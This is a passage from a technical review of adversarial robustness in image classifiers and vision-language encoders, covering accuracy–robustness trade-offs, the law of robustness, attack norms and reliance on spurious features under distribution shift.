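Guo and colleagues assume that allowed perturbations change only the non-smooth part, by at most $\rho$. The input to $h$ then changes by at most $\eta\rho$. If the Lipschitz constant of $h$ is no more than $L_h$, the output changes by at most $L_h\eta\rho$. A developer who requires this product to be no more than $\varepsilon$ therefore imposes a cap:

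$$\eta \;\le\; \eta_{\max} = \frac{\varepsilon}{L_h\,\rho}$$

The next assumption is that a good fit requires the non-smooth part. The average loss on ordinary data is at least $\psi_{\text{fit}}(\eta)$, a function that falls as $\eta$ rises. If the developer also wants this loss to be at most $\alpha$, then $\eta$ must be at least $\eta_{\min}$, the smallest weight at which $\psi_{\text{fit}}(\eta) \le \alpha$. If $\eta_{\min}$ exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, no model in the family meets both requirements.

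Finally, Guo and colleagues assume that in at least one test environment $e$ the loss is at least $\psi_e(\eta)$, which also falls as $\eta$ rises. Because $\eta$ cannot exceed the cap, the worst-environment risk satisfies

$$R_{\text{env}} \;\ge\; \psi_e(\eta_{\max})$$

Suppose $L_h = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$ (all numbers here are invented), so the cap equals $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the loss on ordinary data is at least $0.30 - 0.5\eta$. Meeting a target loss of 0.15 on that data then requires $\eta$ to be at least 0.3. In the shifted environment, let the loss be at least $0.6 - 0.75\eta$, or zero where this expression is negative.

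| Stability limit $\varepsilon$ | Weights that meet both requirements | Lower limit on worst-environment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | No model qualifies |
| 0.3 | 0.3 only | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 |

The target for ordinary data determines whether any model qualifies, but it does not appear in the formula for the lower limit on worst-environment risk. If the developer accepted a loss of 0.25 on ordinary data, weights of 0.1 or more would meet the target. Models would then qualify at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where the lower limit is 0.45. The limit at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ would still be 0.30.

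### Conditions that the theorem leaves out

The theorem's stated assumptions do not guarantee its conclusion that the floor is always above zero. They require $\psi_e$ to be positive at $\eta = 0$, where the model ignores the non-smooth part, but $\psi_e$ can still reach zero before the cap, as it does in the last row of the table. The proof also needs $\psi_e(\eta_{\max})$ to be positive. This assumption is easy to add, but it means that the floor depends on how strict the stability limit is relative to the needs of the task, and that freezing the model does not create a floor by itself.

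The loss at the cap can also have other causes. If label noise kept the shifted loss from falling below 0.10 at any weight, removing the stability limit would lower a floor of 0.30 only to 0.10, so the limit would account for the other 0.20.

In addition, the assumption covers only one shifted environment. Guo and colleagues point out that the non-smooth part can be informative in a knowledge graph and mostly noise in a citation graph. Suppose that the losses in two environments are $0.6 - 0.75\eta$ and $0.1 + 0.8\eta$. The single weight with the lowest worst-case loss is about 0.32, which gives a loss of about 0.36 in both. A cap of 0.4 then has no effect, because the developer would choose a smaller weight anyway. The difficulty comes from having to use one weight in both environments, a problem that Guo and colleagues' routed model is meant to ease.

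Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only one family of models. This restriction matters because a single number controls the whole non-smooth part in that family. If perturbations affected only some of the non-smooth features, a more flexible network could rely less on those and keep the others, while still being a static rule.

### When a model is more stable than its certificate

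The theorem's stability requirement applies to the product $L_h\eta\rho$, a certificate (guaranteed upper limit) for the stability risk. The true risk can be much lower.

The certificate can be large even when the stability risk is zero. Suppose that $L_h$ is still 2 and $\rho$ is still 0.5, the smooth part is zero, and the non-smooth part is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let $h$ rise with slope 2 from −1 to +1 as its input goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and stay flat outside that range. With $\eta = 1$, a perturbed input still has a value of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, so the output does not change. The model makes no errors and its stability risk is zero, but its certificate is $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 1$, far above a limit of 0.4.

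If the developer lowers $\eta$ to 0.4 to satisfy the certificate and keeps $h$ the same, the inputs to $h$ become 0.4 and −0.4, which lie on the steep part of the function. The outputs shrink to 0.8 and −0.8, and a perturbation can now change them by 0.4. In this case, satisfying the certificate makes the model less accurate and less stable.

Certificates are still useful where an exhaustive search is infeasible, but a floor on worst-case error derived from a certificate applies only to models proved stable by that method. A model that is stable for other reasons may have a lower worst-case error.

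### The argument from separated classes

The model in this example can be both accurate and stable because a perturbation of 0.5 is too small to move an input from one class to the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to any number of classes. It calls data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and proves that such data always have a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size $r$.

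The proof constructs the classifier directly. For each class $i$, compute the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, and divide it by $r$:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r}$$

The classifier chooses the class with the smallest score. An unaltered input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class's score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The scores have a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, so a function can be smooth enough for robustness and still separate the classes perfectly.

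Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in four datasets to see whether real data are separated. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects and animals), and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs). The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual perturbation size |
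|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance is more than twice the usual perturbation size. Yang and colleagues conclude that these tasks do not inherently require a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and they attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

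Their experiments give this explanation some support. An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 classified about 93% of perturbed training images correctly but only 44% of perturbed test images. The network could evidently fit the perturbed examples, but it did not generalize well to new ones.

They then tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and often improves performance on new data. They combined it with TRADES, a training method introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). TRADES divides the error under attack into ordinary errors and errors that appear only after a perturbation, and lets the developer choose how much weight to give each. On SVHN, dropout raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout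 therefore reduced the loss of clean accuracy from robust training but did not eliminate it, since an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7%.

### What distances between samples leave open

Yang and colleagues' theorem covers all the inputs that each class could produce, but they measured only the images in a dataset. They acknowledge this difference and argue that images close to another class must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets.

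The task of Tsipras and colleagues shows a weakness in this argument. Suppose we draw 100,000 examples of each class from the version with 10,000 weak features. Any two examples differ by random amounts in thousands of features, and the distance between them is the largest of those differences. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the perturbation size of 0.06. The classes would look extremely well separated in this sample, although no classifier for this task can be both 99% accurate and robust.

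Yang and colleagues correctly note that the classes are not separated in the task's full distribution, because normal distributions have no outer limit. But their measurements could not have shown this, because in high dimensions a perturbation can make an input statistically typical of another class without bringing it near any particular example of that class.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers usually choose perturbations too small for a person to notice, so people are proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate this argument and reply that machines outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. The human example therefore shows that robustness is compatible with human accuracy,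 but leaves open whether a robust model could match the best machine.

### A trade-off caused by limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues also show that training on perturbed examples can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists and every label is correct. Their analysis uses linear models with more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm.

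In their three-dimensional example, with numbers added for illustration, the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with label 1, and the shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). If an altered example, (1, 1, 0), is added, whose correct label is also 1, the shortest weight vector that fits both is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

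The effect on clean accuracy depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary data. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because the extra information, though accurate, did not determine all the weights, and the preference for short weights led to a worse solution. One more correct example, (1, 0, 0) with label 1, would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero.

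If this explanation holds for neural networks, adversarial training should reduce clean accuracy less as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments, most clearly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful.

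The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which the accuracy lost by guarding against weak perturbations first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero. If the perturbations are strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. The CIFAR-10 result fits the weak case, but a shrinking gap in a finite dataset does not prove that the gap would close with more data.

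Unlabelled data provide another way to test this explanation. In robust self-training, the developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of new inputs, then trains a second model on both the original and the new data, including perturbed versions of the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with no label noise and unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its error under perturbation is as low as its clean error.

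With 500,000 extra images on CIFAR-10, the method achieved higher clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 91.8%, still below the 95.2% of an ordinary network. More data therefore recovers part of the lost accuracy at this perturbation size. The remaining difference could come from fragile features or from still having too little data.

### How large a stable network must be

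A lack of parameters is another possible cause. Raghunathan and colleagues consider this unlikely for deep networks, because such networks can fit even randomly labelled data perfectly. But Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting data with a smooth function requires many more parameters than merely fitting them.

Let there be $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, and let $P$ be the number of parameters. The labels contain noise with average variance $\sigma^2$. If a model's average squared error on the training data is below $\sigma^2$ by a margin $\tau$, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies

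$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this lower bound. To keep the Lipschitz constant at a fixed, moderate value, a network needs roughly $nd$ parameters, whereas about $n$ are enough to fit the data without any smoothness.

The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. It means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. The probability that such a function matches random noise in the labels on all $n$ examples is therefore only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $P$ parameters contains about $e^P$ meaningfully different functions, so $P$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a realistic chance of fitting the noise.

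Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is close to the best possible. Placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training example fits all the labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant, and describing these bumps takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the bound with published experiments on MNIST, in which accuracy under attack rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and continued to improve up to about 3 million. The formula gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, depending on how the effective dimension of the images is estimated. For ImageNet, it gives an estimate of at least 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke describe these comparisons as highly speculative. The comparisons depend on guesses about the effective dimension and the amount of noise, and the experiments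 measured accuracy on new images, which the theorem does not cover.

### What the size bound does not promise

The bound gives a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters can still be unstable. Training has to produce a smooth function from among the many that fit the data, and ordinary training does not specifically favor smooth ones.

The bound also applies only to models that fit noise in the labels. A developer can avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. If the labels contain no noise, the theorem sets no limit, because even a small family of functions may include a smooth one that is exactly right. Compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound, however. If the small network fits the noisy training data, its own size sets the limit, up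 to a logarithmic factor.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be stable on the inputs it receives, as in the example with the flat regions. The theorem therefore sets no lower bound on stability risk, and it does not cover accuracy in a new environment.

Later work has relaxed some of its conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption but keeps the assumption of noisy labels. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another. It also states the original bound with explicit constants, and the resulting guarantee is numerically weak. With 14 million images of 200,000 dimensions, a margin of 0.1 and Gaussian inputs, the proven lower bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 20,000 parameters. The theorem is therefore better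 evidence for how the required size grows with the data than for the size a particular network needs.

### The size of the perturbation decides

The main disagreement stems from different assumptions about whether an allowed perturbation can make an input of one class typical of another. If it can, accuracy and stability conflict regardless of the amount of data or the number of parameters. Otherwise, an accurate and stable function exists, and any remaining loss comes from the data, the training method, the size of the network or the way the developer certifies stability.

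The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues requires perturbations of at least $2m$, but their task also allows smaller ones. For these, one can calculate how well the classifier that averages the weak features performs, using the same 10,000 features and $m = 0.03$.

| Largest change to each feature | Robust accuracy of the averaging classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% |
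| 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% |

When perturbations have a size of 0.01, the classifier that uses the weak features is still more accurate under attack than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. A developer would therefore have no reason to give up the weak features. Relying on the strong feature alone is more robust only when perturbations exceed about 0.014.

The definition of a correct answer also matters. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes perturbations that change the true class from those that don't, and measures that keep the original label from measures that use the true label of the altered input. Liu warns that confusing such definitions can make compatible results look contradictory. Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label, but at a perturbation size of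 0.06, the great majority of naturally occurring inputs that look like the attacked ones have the opposite label. The averaging classifier would almost always be right if the evaluator scored it by that opposite label.

Evidence from human observers suggests that people can still recognise most pictures in standard image benchmarks after the usual perturbations, so much of the accuracy that robust networks lose on these benchmarks is probably avoidable in principle. This is less certain for the last few percentage points, which may depend on fragile details that people do not use.

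Other tasks have a much smaller margin. In the earlier example of two similar species, a disturbance of 0.1 can reduce the texture signal of +0.1 or −0.1 to zero, so no network can then identify the species from texture alone. If disturbances never exceed 0.05, the two signals remain distinct, and a network can rely fully on texture as long as its output changes steeply between them and stays flat around each one.

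## What adversarial training costs and which features it favours

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, even in the best recent models. It also changes which features a network relies on, favouring some that are hard to perturb but stop predicting the label in a new environment.

### The price for image classifiers

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy adversarial training loses on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the standard test, an attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 4 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, written 4/255. AutoAttack, a program that combines four attack methods, searches within that limit for a change that causes an error.

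*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model for each test. The last column gives the average gap in clean accuracy between all the robust models on that test and ordinary networks of exactly the same architecture.

| Images and largest perturbation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average gap to ordinary networks |
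|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last column leaves out comparisons in which Bunzel substituted a similar architecture. At least one of these comparisons looks wrong, because the implied baseline for the top CIFAR-100 model is 95.34%, which is the substitute's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10. The averages also include old and weak models. But the best ordinary ImageNet classifier reaches 91.0%, 12.2 points above the most robust one, though differences in size and training data probably explain part of the gap.

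The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so stronger ones may exist elsewhere. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list nearly the same result for the best of four robust networks they tested. On a sample of 1,000 images, its accuracy was 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack.

Networks that share a training recipe give a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) lists accuracies for ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. A ResNet-50 had a clean ImageNet accuracy of 75.8% after ordinary training, 72.1% after adversarial training at 1/255, 63.9% at 4/255 and 54.5% at 8/255. At 4/255, the smaller ResNet-18 lost 17 points and a wider version of the ResNet-50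 lost 9. This fits the theory that a smooth function needs more parameters, although three networks are too few to test it.

### The price for frozen vision-language encoders

Many systems that answer questions about pictures reuse an image encoder such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without training on the categories, by checking which phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", matches it best.

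Ordinary CLIP has no resistance to attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured one version's ImageNet accuracy at 76.6% on clean images and 0% under attack with a perturbation size of 4/255. Two common remedies, TeCoA and FARE, briefly fine-tune CLIP on perturbed ImageNet images. At the same perturbation size, TeCoA scored 74.9% on clean images and 42.5% under attack, and FARE scored 70.8% and 35.4%.

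Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start, on a large collection of web images. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, scored 74.8% on clean images and 60.0% under attack. They report that this robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, but they had no ordinary encoder of the same size and training data for comparison, and ΔCLIP is larger than the CLIP models in their tables. It also loses accuracy on some tasks. On satellite images it scored 37.8%, while a smaller ordinary CLIP scored 62.6%. Adversarial training also often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training.

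Adversarial training can reduce accuracy substantially even for very small perturbations. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports 56.1% clean accuracy and 33.6% accuracy under attack for a smaller CLIP encoder with perturbations of 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets.

Most of the change that makes these encoders robust seems to happen early in the network. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes an experiment that progressively replaced parts of ordinary CLIP with the matching parts of TeCoA or FARE. Robustness levelled off after the first few replacements. The layer that first encodes the image and the first attention block mattered most. This suggests adversarial fine-tuning mainly changes which low-level details reach the rest of the network.

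### Three ways to limit an attack

An attack budget can limit the largest change to any single feature (the ℓ∞ norm), the Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). With a budget of 0.5 and four features, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, an ℓ2 attacker can change each feature by 0.25 and an ℓ1 attacker can change each by 0.125.

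Moayeri and colleagues show that this choice affects how much a network relies on spurious features. In their linear model, the target is $Y = \beta \cdot X + \text{noise}$, where the true weights $\beta$ are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core features, and so with the target, but add no information about the target beyond what the core features provide. All variables are normally distributed.

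For a predictor with weights $w$, let $s$ be the root-mean-square error on unperturbed inputs. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the features and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise,

$$s^2 = (w-\beta)^\top \Sigma\,(w-\beta) + \sigma^2$$

An attacker with budget $\rho$ can change the prediction by at most $\rho\lVert w\rVert_*$. Here $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the length of $w$ for an ℓ2 attack, the largest single weight for an ℓ1 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack. The attacker always pushes in the direction that increases the existing error, so an error of size $|e|$ becomes $|e| + \rho\lVert w\rVert_*$. The average size of a normally distributed error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about $0.8s$. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging therefore gives the adversarial loss:

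$$L_{\text{adv}}(w) = s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_*\,s + \rho^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2$$

The first term is the clean loss. The other two grow with the weights, so adversarial training leads to smaller weights but a higher clean loss.

### Why ℓ1 and ℓ2 training use spurious features

With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the true weights and ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training reduces the weight on the core features, which leaves part of the target unexplained. A correlated spurious feature can explain some of that part, but whether it is worth using depends on how much its weight adds to $\lVert w\rVert_*$.

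Suppose a predictor has a weight of 0.93 on the core feature, and training adds a weight of 0.1 on a spurious one. The length of the weight vector rises only from 0.930 to 0.935, so the extra feature makes the predictor barely more vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack. It makes the predictor no more vulnerable to an ℓ1 attack, because the largest weight is still 0.93. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the weights matters, and it rises to 1.03, so the spurious weight adds as much vulnerability as any other weight of the same size. The attacks differ because an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide a limited budget among the features, whereas an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget.

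A spurious feature can still be worth using under ℓ∞ if it has a larger scale, because it then needs less weight for the same effect. With one core and one spurious feature, the formula gives the spurious feature weight only if its standard deviation, multiplied by the correlation between the two features, exceeds the core feature's standard deviation.

The next table applies the formula to invented numbers. The target equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The core and spurious features have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a variance of 1 except in the last row. The attack budget is 0.5. In the new environment, the spurious feature keeps its variance but is uncorrelated with the core feature.

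| Attack in training | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Clean loss in training environment | Clean loss in new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.93 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature three times as large | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the best predictor using only the core feature has an adversarial loss of 0.32, and adding the spurious feature reduces it to 0.29. In the new environment, the core-only predictor's loss is still 0.32, but the loss with both features rises to 0.41, so the added robustness depended on the spurious feature's correlation with the label.

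Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets shifted more weight to the spurious features, while ℓ∞ training put no weight on them until the researchers scaled them up. With a very large ℓ1 budget, all the weights become equal, so if four of ten features are core, 60% of the squared weight is on the spurious ones.

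In the model, core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. This is fairly accurate for backgrounds but not for an object's colour, because colour and shape share pixels.

### Tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. The 20 covered two network sizes and two types of training attack, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with five attack budgets for each combination.

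One test used ImageNet-9, whose images combine the object from one photograph with the background of another. In one version the new background comes from the same class, so a fish might still appear in water, and in the other it is random. The difference in accuracy between the two, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on matching backgrounds. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, and the one with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9%. That network is an extreme case, with a clean ImageNet accuracy of only 56%.

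Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures that show land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird. The researchers retrained only the final layer of each network and compared its accuracy on matching and mismatched pictures.

They also added noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured which reduced accuracy more, both on a 10-class task and on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task.

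| Result relative to ordinary training | ℓ2 networks | ℓ∞ networks |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger gap on Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Less sensitive to the object than to its surroundings, 10 classes | Yes | Yes |
| Less sensitive to the object than to its surroundings, 1,000 classes | Yes | No |

The evidence for ℓ2 training is consistent, and further tests on five other architectures gave the same result. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is much weaker, since five networks out of ten is no more than expected by chance. On wider ResNets, ℓ∞ training sometimes appeared to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory does not explain. The weaker evidence for ℓ∞ training matters because the ImageNet leaderboard and the robust CLIP encoders use ℓ∞ attacks.

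Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the backgrounds explains the difference between the 10-class and 1,000-class tasks. With ten classes, the backgrounds are so different that an attacker would need a large change to make one resemble another, while a smaller change is enough with a thousand. This fits the linear model, but they did not measure the scale directly.

### Corrupted pictures and unfamiliar rooms

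Moayeri and colleagues also compared two datasets that test robustness to different kinds of shift. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur to the whole picture, so the background still matches the object. ObjectNet contains photographs people took of household objects in their homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

Adversarially trained networks had lower accuracy on both ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. The drop on ImageNet-C was proportional to their drop on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the drop on ObjectNet was proportionally larger. The researchers conclude that adversarial training harms performance under shift specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

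The comparison of ratios does not fully support this. Suppose accuracy on ObjectNet were always 30 points below accuracy on ImageNet, whatever the training method. A network with 75% on ImageNet would have 45% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.60, and one with 60% would have 30%, a ratio of 0.50. The ratio would fall only because the second network is less accurate. ObjectNet's viewpoints and rotations could also cause part of the loss. The ImageNet-9 results are better evidence about backgrounds, because only the background changes between its two versions.

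### A spurious colour that improves robustness

Some researchers blame adversarial vulnerability on spurious correlations, which would mean that a network relying on spurious features is easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images, making most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. They then gave networks ordinary training on datasets that varied in how closely the tint matched the class.

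Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint predicted the class better, as long as the test images had the same tints. Accuracy improved up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual perturbation size for CIFAR-10, so a small attack could not erase it. A similar experiment with brightness gave the same result.

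The experiment is artificial, but it shows that a feature can be spurious and still hard to disturb. Researchers often fail to distinguish spurious features from fragile ones. For example, Binkyte and colleagues write that overfitting to spurious signals improves accuracy but reduces robustness. They cite Tsipras and colleagues for this, but the fragile features in that paper's theoretical example are not spurious.

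### Newer evidence from vision-language models

Results for CLIP encoders are consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' ObjectNet finding, but they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary CLIP scored 68.9% on ObjectNet, while TeCoA scored 39.6% and FARE 43.9%, even though both were within five points of the ordinary CLIP on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could cause this loss even without attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfitted to ImageNet, but they did not test an encoder fine-tuned on clean images.

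Their figures allow a partial check, because they include versions of TeCoA and FARE trained on the same data at 2/255 and at 4/255, and comparing these shows the effect of a stronger attack in training.

| Clean test images | TeCoA, 2/255 to 4/255 | FARE, 2/255 to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.1% to 74.9% | 74.5% to 70.8% |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 58.4% to 54.2% | 59.7% to 56.7% |
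| Paintings, cartoons and similar (ImageNet-R) | 80.1% to 74.4% | 85.5% to 80.2% |
| Household objects (ObjectNet) | 47.6% to 39.6% | 53.4% to 43.9% |
| Hard natural photographs (ImageNet-A) | 32.5% to 19.8% | 40.6% to 23.7% |

Training with stronger attacks lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 points on ObjectNet but by only 3 to 5 points on sketches, slightly less than on ImageNet. Overfitting to ImageNet is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless stronger attacks also worsen overfitting. Greater reliance on backgrounds does not fully fit either, because sketches usually have little or no background, and an encoder that relied on one should have lost more accuracy on them.

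ΔCLIP scored 63.3% on ObjectNet, between the 59.9% and 68.9% scored by two ordinary CLIP models. Because it differs from both in size and training data, these results show only that a robust encoder can do reasonably well on ObjectNet.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 vision-language models on unusual but unperturbed images and on pictures with misleading text. Robust CLIP encoders averaged 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores. A written label is large and has high contrast, so small perturbations barely affect it, and training a network to resist them gives it no reason to ignore the label. But the low score on the labelled photographs does not prove that the text misled the encoders, which may just have become worse at recognising the objects.

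Attacks on one of Wang and colleagues' robust systems provide more direct evidence that text influences its answers. The attacks searched for perturbations that would make the system output a chosen sentence, such as one advising people to sell their stocks. At 16/255, some perturbations seemed to contain visible parts of the sentence. The attack method was not designed to produce letters, so writing was apparently an effective way to change the system's output.

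### Fine detail and broad patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to differences between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Pixel noise is most noticeable in fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly alter broad patterns. Training a network to withstand one kind of change may therefore give little protection against the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness* (Yin and others, 2019) studies how changes to the training images affect which frequencies a network is sensitive to.

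Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Models Out Of Line*, compared many CIFAR-10 networks that differed in architecture and in how they were pruned (had some of their weights removed). Among other things, they measured the size of the Jacobian, the slope of the network's output at the inputs it receives. This is a local counterpart of the Lipschitz constant, so a small Jacobian means the network is stable against small random disturbances.

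For networks pruned in the traditional way, the Jacobian explained only 11% to 20% of the variation in accuracy on a new test set and on images with altered brightness, contrast, focus or pixelation. For another pruning method, it explained 36% on the new test set, 64% on blurred images and 75% on pixelated ones. Stability therefore predicted accuracy best when the shift affected fine detail, but only for some networks.

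The researchers also measured sensitivity to broad patterns. They changed the strengths of an image's low-frequency waves towards those of another image in 100 steps, without moving the waves. This alters the picture's overall look but usually preserves its edges, so a person can still recognise the object. They recorded the step at which each network's prediction first changed.

Among networks pruned before training, those that kept their prediction longer were more accurate on images with altered contrast but less accurate on pixelated images. Networks pruned in the other two ways did not show this conflict. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure consistently explains accuracy under shift. Their results are correlations from networks that were not adversarially trained, so the results do not show how adversarial training would affect accuracy in fog.

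Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training caused no extra loss of accuracy on ImageNet-C, but this may not apply to the dataset's weather corruptions, which include fog. They report accuracy only under noise, blur and digital corruptions.

### When stability helps under shift

Stability training improves accuracy in a new environment when the features it discourages are also the unreliable ones. This benefit cannot occur in the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, because ordinary training already ignores the spurious features there. Real networks still use backgrounds after ordinary training, so adversarial training could reduce their reliance on them.

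With a small change to the model, adversarial training can help. Suppose the target has a variance of 1, and the core feature measures it with a noise variance of 0.25. The spurious feature is an equally good measurement in training but is unrelated to the target in the new environment. Ordinary regression relies equally on both. If the spurious feature is multiplied or divided by 5, ordinary regression adjusts the weight to compensate and its predictions stay the same, but the predictions from ℓ∞ training change. The results below are for a budget of 0.2.

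| Training | Clean loss in training environment | Clean loss in new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, either scale | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ training, spurious feature divided by 5 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ℓ∞ training, spurious feature multiplied by 5 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

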